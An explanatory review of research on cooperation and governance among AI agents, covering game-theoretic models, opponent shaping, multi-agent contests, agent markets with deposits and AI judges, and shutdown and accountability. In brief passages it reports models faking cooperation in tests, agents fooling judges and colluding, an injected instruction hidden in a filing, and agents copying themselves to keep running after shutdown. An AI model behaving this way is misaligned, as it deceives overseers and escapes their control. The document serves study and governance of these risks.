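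The standard mathematical model of learning by trial and reward, the Markov decision process, leaves out such reactions. It has five parts: the possible states S, the possible actions A, a transition rule P(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R, and a discount factor γ like the one for repeated games. For a booking system, the state could be which tables are free, the action a booking, and the reward a confirmed seat. The system looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]. P and R do not depend on π, so the model assumes that restaurants release tables in the same pattern no matter how the system books.

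In a Markov game, several players each have their own actions, policy and reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. If the restaurants and rival booking systems adjust to the first system's policy π, its transition rule also depends on π and becomes P_π(s′|s, a). The system then has no single best policy, because the best policy depends on the other players' policies. The players may settle into any of several equilibria, some much worse for everyone than others.

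Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as J_train(π) − J_deploy(π), a policy's performance under the old rule P minus its performance under P_π. Suppose a diner has a 50% chance of getting a table, and each phantom booking adds 2 percentage points if restaurants behave as they did in the training data. Ten phantom bookings then seem to give a 70% chance. But if restaurants respond by overbooking, and this takes off 3 points per phantom booking, the real chance is 40% and the gap is 30 points. An eleventh phantom booking would appear to raise the chance by 2 points but would actually lower it by 1.

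Trivedi and colleagues call this property self-undermining. It holds when ∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0, meaning that the policy change that raises training performance fastest lowers performance in deployment. They prove that this happens if the others' reactions are strong enough and hurt the system that provoked them. It is a large assumption that the reactions hurt, because they can also help. For example, restaurants might hold tables for a booking system whose users always turn up. The proof explains how a policy that exploits others can lower its own performance in deployment, but it doesn't show that training on fixed data always produces such policies.

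People and institutions are known to change their behaviour in response to automated systems. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, which makes them more dependent on it. Universities revised their honour codes in response to plagiarism detectors and are now revising them again because of AI writing tools. Other machines react too. On electricity grids, automated devices that follow the same price signal can all switch on and then all switch off, which makes the grid less stable.

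### Would a more capable model predict the reactions?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable model could not learn P_π in advance, including how restaurants will respond to it, because the necessary data cannot exist until the new system has operated at scale among people who know about it. People may also react to being predicted, so the system has to model their model of it, and so on, but it must stop at some level. Their main evidence is financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears.

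This reply seems too strong. Markets are hard to predict partly because many traders have similar abilities, and a system far more capable than those around it might not have the same difficulty. A forecast also doesn't have to fail just because people react to it. A booking system could learn from experience how many phantom bookings restaurants will tolerate before they start to overbook, and make no more than that.

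But that system would still be taking tables from other diners. Better prediction closes the gap between training and deployment without making the system more cooperative, just as a player who can predict the other's move in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma still scores more by defecting. Evidence from language models supports this. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post by Tewolde, cites one study in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less, and another in which reasoning models became free-riders, benefiting from a common pot without contributing to it. In Tewolde's own experiments, the only model that sometimes cooperated without outside incentives was GPT-4o, from 2024.

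Trivedi and colleagues also reply that even a system that predicted everything correctly would be deciding for people who had no chance to contest the decision or contribute what they know. They argue that people stop going along with arrangements they consider illegitimate, which then collapse.

Developers could also train models to cooperate, as they already train them to be helpful and honest. Trivedi and colleagues object that this training rewards good behaviour against a fixed body of human feedback, while users and rivals later look for weaknesses in the finished model. Some models have also learned to appear cooperative in tests while pursuing other aims. Trivedi and colleagues accept that researchers already train agents alongside other agents that adapt, but say this work has little influence on how companies build their leading models. They are criticising the industry's priorities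 more than what training can achieve, so a lot depends on how well the alternative methods work.

### Practising with many kinds of partner

Agents that train only with one another can develop habits that unfamiliar partners don't share. Researchers usually address this by training each agent with a varied population of partners. No single habit works with all of them, so the agent has to respond to how its current partner behaves.

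This makes agents more robust, but according to *CooT*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they often can't adapt efficiently to partners unlike those they trained with. Retraining an agent for each new partner would take far too many interactions. *CooT* instead relies on in-context learning, in which a model uses what has happened so far to adapt, without changing its internal numbers. Language models do the same when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

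### Learning how the other party learns

Partners may also be learning. The standard algorithms that settle on mutual defection in repeated games ignore this, because each agent treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that knew its partner was learning could consider how its own behaviour now will change what its partner does later. Methods that build this into an agent are called opponent shaping.

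*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) traces opponent shaping to LOLA, a 2018 method in which an agent calculates how its move will affect its opponent's next learning step. When two LOLA agents played each other, they learned tit for tat. But LOLA assumes the agent knows its opponent's learning rule, and it looks only one step ahead. M-FOS, a 2022 method, avoids both limits. The agent plays many games in a row while its opponent learns between them, and it is rewarded for its total score.

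Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy, the learner, updated itself after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after five games, so it could learn how its play in early games affected the learner in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, whereas the shaper led the learner to play in a way that the shaper could exploit. The same happened when the shaper and learner played Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, and in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that favours cooperation, the shaper improved the results for both copies.

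This kind of exploitation is called extortion, and it can work even on a partner that looks after its own interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets -0.5. An extorting agent could cooperate half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects then averages 0 in the long run, while one that always cooperates averages 0.25. The partner does better by always cooperating, which gives the extorting agent an average of 1.25.

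Extortion can also lead to cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with fixed habits. The researchers created each simple opponent by randomly setting how likely it was to cooperate in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent they faced.

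These agents learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the simple opponents, or told the agents at the start of each game whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting.

Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to adapt to each of them within a game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, so both cooperated more within each game, and training then reinforced this cooperation.

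This is encouraging because language models already adapt in context and train on varied material, so the method needs no special mechanisms. But the experiment used small networks and a two-player game with two moves, and the cooperation came from each agent's ability to put pressure on the other. The frozen agent could adapt within a game but could not learn to apply pressure in return, and it ended up with the smaller share. Many people who deal with such agents might be in a similar position.

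### Scoring cooperation among strangers

An agent can cooperate well with familiar partners and badly with others, so researchers also test agents with strangers. They first did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, using a set of environments called Melting Pot. The Concordia Contest, which the Cooperative AI Foundation ran with Google DeepMind and several universities in 2024, applied the approach to language models.

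In Concordia, language-model agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the "game master", decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, contestants on a reality show, and workers deciding whether to strike. In each, an agent does well for itself only if it finds gains it can share with others. Somebody still has to choose whose gains count. The strike setting, for example, treats striking as the cooperative choice even though the boss loses by it.

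All teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote only the code that manages an agent's memory and prompts. The organisers tested the agents in scenarios new to the teams. In "resident" tests, most players ran the submitted agent and a few were strangers, to see whether the group could keep cooperating despite uncooperative newcomers. In "visitor" tests, a single copy of the agent joined a group of strangers and had to work out their customs.

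The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Agents were worst at persuading others, following conventions, negotiating, coordinating and discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 of the 25 final submissions did better than the organisers' best baseline agent, but Smith and colleagues found a statistically clear advantage for only five.

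The five best submissions and a baseline agent then played one another in a final. The agent that had ranked first came last on Elo, a chess rating system, below even the baseline. The winner had previously ranked fourth. Other ways of counting the results put the former leader fourth in the final instead of sixth, so its exact place matters little, but its rank clearly depended on which other agents were playing.

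The scores are now mostly of historical interest because the contest used a small model from 2024. Several teams also reported much better results on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. Google DeepMind rebuilt the contest software in August 2025 so that researchers can assemble new scenarios from ready-made parts, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* explains. The United Nations University has since released a version that requires no programming.

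AI agents looked better in negotiation tests from 2026. In *Cooperate to Compete*, people and language models raced to complete secret objectives and could make private deals that nobody enforced. The best AI model kept its agreements significantly more often than the best human players. On average, the AI agents also accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for the humans. An agent that keeps its word and bargains less may be easy to deal with, but it might get worse terms for whoever it represents.

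The solipsism paper argues that tests like the Concordia Contest do not go far enough, although four of its five authors worked on that contest. It calls for "dynamic" evaluation, in which the other players change their strategies in response to the agent under test. The tester would have to decide how deeply the players model one another and which equilibrium counts as success. Scores would also have to be comparable, which is difficult because two agents that provoke different reactions have in effect taken different tests. Trivedi and colleagues know of no existing method that meets all these requirements.

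### Contests that reward harming rivals

Contests can also encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a July 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation post, Caspar Oesterheld considers a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else and the highest total score wins. Suppose players occasionally get a chance to secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points without changing their own. Players who care only about their own points have no reason to do it, but those who care about rank always do, because the opponent may fall below them in the table. They might even give up a few of their own points for the chance.

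Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only against its own, so no strategy competes for rank with an opponent whose score it can lower. However, with 40 entrants, each strategy would meet about 20 opponents instead of 39, which makes its score a less reliable guide to its quality. Outsiders could also undo the split by combining the two rankings, or by running a full tournament themselves if the organisers publish the strategies.

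Oesterheld suspects that this effect is small in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt others at little loss to oneself, and larger in complex environments. The effect also grows as the number of serious contenders shrinks, and a contest with only two entrants is pure conflict. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that language models under competitive pressure in debates developed a range of socially harmful behaviours.

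Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite narrowly as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, and they worry that it could lead to catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems. A strategy that hurts others to win a tournament may not be spiteful in this sense. But if developers used rankings from such tournaments to decide which agents to copy or train further, they would be selecting for harmful behaviour whatever its motive.

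### Changing the game instead of the agents

Cooperative training helps only if developers choose to use it, and the operator of a platform open to everyone's agents can't count on that. Tewolde therefore asks which features of the interaction itself lead self-interested agents to cooperate. Tewolde's post describes the CoopEval experiments, in which researchers kept the models and games the same and changed only the mechanism around them. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across five games. A score of 0 means everyone defects, and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

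| Mechanism | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again | 0.587 |
| Reputation | New partners see an agent's recent record | 0.321 |
| Reputation with longer histories | They also see the records of its past partners | 0.227 |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 0.695 |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what they do | 0.801 |

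In theory, the four kinds of mechanism are equally good. Tewolde reports a proof that each can sustain any outcome that all players strictly prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. In practice, the models had to understand the mechanism and use it well. A contract states what each action will cost, while in a reputation system an agent must interpret a stranger's history. The longer histories lowered the scores, perhaps because the extra detail distracted the models. Tewolde's team tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a better reputation system might change the ranking of the mechanisms.

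Competition alone may not weed out uncooperative AI. Trivedi and colleagues argue that it favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as when the same partners meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish bad behaviour. Tewolde's team simulated competition by making the more successful models more common. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, as the one model that sometimes cooperated died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score rose to at least 0.99.

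Agents could also use such mechanisms against outsiders, so Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each one, much as AI companies publish documents about their models. The card would list what the mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, how it performed in tests and which safety failures it produced.

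## Rules, markets and contracts among agents

In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, software enforced every contract and kept every agent's record. Agents with different owners usually have no shared system to do this. If one company's agent pays another company's agent for a report and receives nonsense, neither owner can overrule the other, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the report. Researchers have therefore proposed markets with their own rules, where agents can hire and pay one another.

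*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal, in which agents trade inside a controlled market with four layers of defence. The first layer, market design, covers identity, payment, penalties and access. The second, baseline agent safety, sets minimum standards for every agent, such as resisting malicious prompts and stopping when an authorised person tells it to. The third, monitoring and oversight, is meant to find problems the rules do not cover. The fourth, regulatory mechanisms, comes from outside the market and includes legal liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one owner can accumulate.

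Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one of the four layers to be enough. If each layer missed one harmful act in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one act in 10,000 would get past all four. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the failures being largely unrelated. This is doubtful, because the agents, the judges that check their work and the monitors may all run on a few leading models and share those models' weaknesses. In the worst case, every layer would miss the same acts, and one in ten would still get through.

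### One job, from entry to payment

Suppose an investor's agent is preparing a report on a company and hires a second agent to extract the revenue figures from the company's filings.

Before the second agent can take any work, its owner must give it an identity by registering a public key, which others can use to check the agent's digital signature but not to forge it. A central directory stores the key with the owner's verified legal identity. Any agents that this agent creates are also linked to the owner, so the owner can't escape responsibility by having one agent launch another.

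Cryptography alone can't establish who is behind a transaction. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and nobody can secretly alter. The American Arbitration Association points out that a blockchain can prove that a particular key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to a particular officer of a particular company. Somebody has to check passports and company records, and even then a cheat with ten shell companies might obtain ten identities.

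The owner also registers a role for the agent, such as data analyst, and the market's software gives the agent only the access that role needs. The agent in this example can read filings but can't run code or move money. If an attacker hides text in a filing instructing any AI that reads it to make a payment, the agent may try to obey but won't be able to. It can still put false figures in its report, because writing the report is its job.

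For high-stakes work, the agent must also place a deposit in escrow, an account that neither side controls. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

The two agents then agree on a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. Besides setting the price, it can limit the job's computing power and rule out certain data. Ordinary code can check that the figures arrived on time and in the right format, but not whether they are the company's revenue. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add an AI judge, which reads the work and the contract and returns a pass or a fail. A pass releases the payment, while a fail blocks it and alerts the market's overseers.

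The judge is an obvious target because it has to read text written by the agent it is judging. That text could contain instructions to the judge or errors the judge doesn't detect. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly, but they don't say how accurate a judge would have to be.

Finally, the result goes into the agent's record, which affects what work it can get next. After a serious breach, the market could immediately revoke the agent's credentials and freeze its deposits.

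### Reputations that anyone can buy

Reputation can work badly when joining is easy, as ERC-8004 shows. It is a proposed standard for open registries in which agents can list themselves and rate one another, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements from Ethereum and two other blockchains, where more than 98% of ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for submitting such a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, so a thousand fake ones would cost about $55. On one of the other blockchains, the fee was less than half a cent.

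*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) concludes that the registry offers none of the guarantees that a trust signal needs. By design, the standard leaves others to filter out unreliable reviewers, but the study found that nobody had yet built the reviewer-reputation systems on which the standard depends.

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every reviewer would need an owner with a verified legal identity, which would make fake reviews harder to produce. Two dishonest owners could still hire each other for pretend jobs and exchange good ratings, so the proposal includes searching the market's records for suspicious patterns, such as money that travels in a circle.

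Agents may also respond poorly to accurate records of past behavior. In reputation games run by Tewolde and colleagues, language models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers that had no record. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80 to 100% of the time. In a market of such agents, an agent that cheated would benefit from discarding its identity and returning as a newcomer, which is another reason to make identities hard to replace.

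### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the agent in the example can earn 100 more by inventing the figures than by reading the filings, and the judge detects 20% of such cheating. If an agent that is caught loses its deposit S but keeps the 100, the expected gain from cheating is 100 - 0.2S, which is negative only if S is more than 500. In general, to deter cheating, the deposit must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

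*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for keeping supply-chain records honest, also considers the case where an agent loses its gain if caught. The agent has an 80% chance of gaining 100 and a 20% chance of losing its deposit, so the deposit has to exceed 80/0.2, or 400. The paper recommends the higher figure for cautious planning.

Both figures depend heavily on the chance of detection, which designers rarely know. *AgentCity* (2026), another proposal for an economy of agents with deposits, assumes a range of detection rates for a language-model judge and uses the midpoint, 50%, as its moderate estimate. In the example, a deposit of just over 200 would be enough to deter cheating at 50%, but it would have to exceed 2,000 at 5%. An agent can also lower the chance of detection by discovering how to fool the judge. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 5%, a deposit of 500 leaves it with an expected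 gain of 75 from cheating.

Judges also make mistakes about honest agents. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) calculates the deposits needed for noisy sensor reports, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The test detects only 7.7% of the smallest distortions studied and 29.4% of the largest. Since honest agents lose their deposits 5% of the time anyway, only the additional risk of losing the deposit deters cheating. The deposit therefore has to be at least 36.8 times the gain for the smallest distortions, which bring in less, and 4.1 times the gain for the largest.

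If the judge in the revenue example also had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the deposit would have to exceed 100/0.15, or about 667. An honest agent would then lose about 33 per job on average. If the job's profit were only 30, honest agents would refuse it.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that deposits have a further cost, because the money can't earn anything elsewhere. If this cost outgrew the fee for honest work, a larger deposit could make cheating more attractive instead of less. The paper excludes this case by assumption and leaves it for future work. Large deposits also favour owners who can afford to lock up a lot of money, which is awkward for a market meant to have many independent participants.

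### A fee for adding redundant data

Deposits deal with agents that break the rules, but an agent can also harm others without breaching any contract. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging for such harm, as a pollution tax does. In their example, many agents search a database, and an agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The market would charge a fee for each new entry, and an algorithm would set the fee based on how closely the entry resembles verified ones.

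They give no prices, but a simple version could charge 2 cents multiplied by the share of an entry that is redundant. Suppose a completely redundant entry costs the other users 2 cents in total, and an agent gains 1 cent from each entry it adds, perhaps because its later searches become slightly more convenient. Without a fee, the agent adds everything. With the fee, it would still add an entry that is 10% redundant, for 0.2 cents, but not one that is 95% redundant, for 1.9 cents.

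Similarity, however, is a poor measure of usefulness. When a second agent independently confirms a revenue figure or corrects one digit of it, its entry is useful but looks redundant. An agent could also make a useless entry look new by adding invented details, unless somebody checks them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information. Making that estimate is the hard part, and whoever makes it effectively sets the price of the information.

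They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, because agents that can act at almost no cost may flood others with offers and requests. They acknowledge that this has downsides. The tax would also fall on useful messages.

### Cheaper agents and a sealed market

Safety checks take time and computing power. Suppose they raise an agent's cost for the revenue job from 10 to 12. A customer who can't tell careful agents from careless ones will choose the one that charges 10, and the careful agents will lose the work or drop their checks. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates, so that careful agents can charge more. This should help when the customer would suffer from careless work. But if the harm falls on somebody else, the customer has little reason to pay the extra 2. Minimum standards for entering the market would limit this problem, unless customers can hire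 cheaper agents outside it.

The proposal therefore depends on a boundary around the market. Agents inside would have no direct access to the open internet, the financial system or critical infrastructure. They would get outside information through approved channels, and a human could check anything they sent out before it took effect.

A completely sealed market would be the safest version, but nobody could use its results. The investor wants the revenue figures to buy or sell shares, and an agent that can place orders through a channel can also place bad ones. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They favour a partly open market in which designers define and monitor every channel, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. Nobody has yet run the experiments needed to find out how open such a market could safely become.

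The proposal as a whole remains untested. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of their market and say that many of its measures still need to be developed in practice. Registries, deposits and judges used elsewhere give some idea of how individual parts might fail, but not of whether the four layers would make up for one another's failures.

### Contracts without intermediaries

A market with a central directory gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. If two people's agents can deal with each other only through a shared platform, the platform's owner controls identity, rules and fees, and can see everything. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) aims to avoid this by having agents find each other, negotiate and check each other's promises directly, using shared security protocols.

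One of its examples is a delivery van entering a residential street. At present nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution, so the council either closes the street to vehicles or lets them all in. If contracts were cheap enough, the van's agent could pay the residents' agents for the fumes. The database fee addresses the same kind of harm with a price set by an algorithm. Bargaining lets the affected parties settle the price themselves, using what the residents know about their own street. However, if fifty households all have to agree, each can hold out for a larger share, and cheaper negotiation doesn't remove that incentive.

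In another example, a borrower shows a lender her financial history and later gets proof that the lender has deleted it. Her agent would first work out what she wants to keep private, then agree on terms with the lender's agent, choose or design a protocol that enforces those terms, and report back with evidence she can check.

ARIA is counting on newer forms of cryptography and on secure hardware. The cryptography lets people compute with encrypted data, or prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data, but it is still impractical for many uses. Secure hardware, which shields a computation from outside interference, can do similar things today but gives weaker guarantees.

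Neither technology replaces the judge in the revenue example. Cryptography can prove that a program ran correctly, but not that a summary is good. It also can't prove that a sensor reading reflects what happened, which is why ARIA is funding research into physical evidence that is hard to fake. Users of secure hardware have to trust its manufacturer. So deals still tend to need intermediaries for the parts that mathematics can't settle, even if those intermediaries no longer see or control the whole deal.

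Privacy also makes oversight harder. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record that lets overseers trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents. Under ARIA's approach, agents reveal only what a particular deal requires, which protects the borrower but would also protect a price-fixing cartel. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography could help them collude against people.

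ARIA's *Scaling Trust* has a budget of nearly £50 million. It centres on an "Arena" where agents will compete on how well they complete tasks and respect their users' security policies. Some entrants will aim only to make other agents break those policies, which should make it a tougher test than most. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* reports an early project in which pairs of language-model agents negotiated agreements and enforced them as smart contracts. It gives no success rates, and contracts among ten or a thousand agents are still a goal.

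There are figures from a board game that Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave to six language models. Two copies of the same model cross a grid of coloured squares, and entering a square costs a chip of that colour. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. They can promise to pay for each other's squares, but the promises aren't binding, and without contracts the players failed to honour 32% of them on average. On boards where neither player could finish alone, the form of the contract made a big difference:

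| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Terms in code, which moves the chips automatically | 79% |
| Terms in ordinary language, which a judge model interprets | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so it was not the main problem. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on average, but each player needed help with two. Players with coded contracts proposed 3 further deals per game, while those with ordinary-language contracts proposed only 1.4, usually because they thought the contract already gave them enough. An agent can therefore lose out even when the other side keeps the contract and the judge reads it correctly.

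On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's score, so the stronger player has little reason to sign one. The evidence is limited because each model played only against itself, mostly once per board. The experiment also used intermediaries, with a judge model writing up the terms and the researchers' software enforcing them.

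### Making collusion unprofitable

*Institutional AI* instead assumes that nobody can rely on an agent's values or on instructions in its prompt, so the rules have to make good behaviour the most profitable choice. As with deposits, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal the gain from breaking the rules. But here the agent pays after the violation, so the institution must be able to collect the penalty.

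A public file sets out the rules. It lists the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended), the evidence that moves an agent from one to another, and how an agent can recover. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public data. Another, the Controller, applies the penalties and logs them.

*Institutional AI* argues that checking the rules scales better than inspecting the agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas designers need to check the rules only once, however many agents join. That seems too optimistic, because designers must also check that agents cannot gain by breaking the rules, and a larger group may find ways to collude that two agents could not.

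Publishing everything also conflicts with the advice of Tomašev and colleagues, who want to keep some triggers for intervention secret because agents will learn to stay just below any limit they know. Agents must know about a penalty to be deterred by it, but they don't need to know exactly how inspectors choose their cases. Tax authorities, for example, publish their penalties but keep many of their audit criteria secret.

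Of the three designs, only *Institutional AI* has had a controlled test with published numbers. In its companion experiment, two language-model firms sold the same two products in a simulated market. Each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered prices. The firms could collude without communicating if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival. The researchers ran the market 90 times with no rules against this, 90 with a written ban in the firms' prompts, and 90 with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit with repeated violations.

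| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

This is the best evidence so far that enforced rules can restrain such agents, but it doesn't quite show deterrence. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the firms often broke the rules, paid, and adjusted afterward. Every round, they also received a notice about their standing and how to improve it. Some of the effect may have come from this more specific guidance rather than from the fines.

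The measurement is also a problem, because the researchers scored collusion using the same two quantities the Oracle looked for, specialisation and market concentration. Firms that learned to keep those numbers low would look less collusive whether or not buyers were better off. The firms' total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, although the fines may account for part of the drop. The researchers warn that agents could game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

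### Who runs the registry and the rules

All three designs allow for many agents with many owners. They differ in how much they leave in the hands of one administrator:

| Design | Who keeps the registry | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | The operator of a central directory | The market's designers, within limits set by outside regulators |
| *Institutional AI* | The operator of the enforcement software | An "institutional modeller" |
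| ARIA | No single keeper, as agents verify one another through shared protocols | The parties to each contract, with system-wide rules still undecided |

Tomašev and colleagues say that their market needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. Whoever controlled the directory could remove a rival's agents, cutting them off from their customers and deposits at once. Whoever did so would effectively own the market, even if it had a million independent agents. Tomašev and colleagues call for administrators who stay accountable and incorruptible, but don't explain how to get them. One partial remedy they mention is to let licensed auditors and insurers compete to inspect agents. This would spread the work of inspection, but someone would still have to grant the licences.

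*Institutional AI* makes abuse easier to notice, because anyone can read the rules and compare them with the log of penalties. But the public has no vote on the rules. The modeller decides which behaviour counts as a violation, and the framework's stated aim is to get agents to behave according to the modellers' preferences. The modeller's control was harmless in the market experiment, since most people agree that cartels are bad. It would matter more in a dispute over, say, which news stories agents may spread.

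ARIA's approach is the most decentralised of the three, and in its thesis ARIA asks who should decide the rules that apply to everyone. Contracts alone can't settle this. The agents on the residential street can agree on a price for the van's fumes only after somebody has decided whether the van must pay the residents to come in or the residents must pay the van to stay out.

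## How human overseers and public institutions keep a say

Someone has to be able to settle questions such as who pays for the van's fumes, and to step in when agents cause harm. Their power to do so depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop or change any of them. Companies that share a marketplace each control only their own agents and need common rules for the rest. On the open internet there is no common authority, so a company can protect itself from other people's agents but can't govern them.

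There is little experience with the harder settings. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other firms and concluded that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in coding.

### Stopping work that agents have passed on

Suppose the investor who wanted a report on a company changes her mind and stops her agent. It has already hired a second agent to read the filings, and the second has started three more. Unless something passes the stop order on, those four agents will keep working and spending money.

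Within one company, Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal sends it to every agent it started, and each of those does the same. This fails if an agent in the chain crashes before passing the signal on, so they also recommend time limits, after which agents shut themselves down, and caps on how many agents can run at once. A one-hour limit does little if an agent can use its last minute to start a successor with a fresh hour, so new agents should inherit only the time their parent has left.

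Tomašev and colleagues want the infrastructure of a shared market to track every delegated task, so that an authorised person can stop all of them. Automated safety systems might need the same power when people would be too slow. The researchers also ask for a safe way to resume, because some stops will be mistakes. Stopping can also do damage, for example if an agent has sold one investment but not yet bought the next.

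Changing an instruction can be as hard as cancelling it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit was a mistake and corrects it to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. Because the seller is another company, the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could have checked again just before committing, or the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period.

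None of this works on the open internet, where nobody can order a stranger's agent to stop. Even cancelling an agent's credentials is difficult there, because no central issuer stays in contact with everyone who might check them. Existing systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, but these work poorly for long-running agents. In the worst case, agents that could copy themselves and obtain computing power would keep running after their owner switched off the originals.

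### Finding who is responsible

An investigator has to find the agent that caused a harm and then the person or company responsible for it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search for the agent can fail. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to spot. Or there may be no decisive step, because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Their example is a market such as retail energy, where a small price cut could lead thousands of households' agents to switch to the same supplier. If that supplier responds by raising its price, the agents may all switch to another, and so on.

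Better records help when there is a decisive step to find. Each company can sign a log of what its own agents did, though a signature doesn't prove that the log is accurate.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), like Tomašev and colleagues, want a registry that links agents to their owners. Their registry would work like licence plates, revealing an owner only when there is a reason to, such as a legal case. They mention a recent cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was eventually traced to OpenAI, and warn that a malicious owner could hide better. A registry would also have to follow agents that split, merge or copy themselves. The scheme could start without legislation, but the agents that investigators most need to trace are the least likely to be in a voluntary registry.

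Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a model for harms with no decisive step. A firm is liable as a whole for what its employees do together, so the victim doesn't have to identify which employee was at fault. This would work well for the retailer with a thousand agents, but it is much harder to apply to the households' agents, which have no common owner, manager or assets.

### More decisions than people can review

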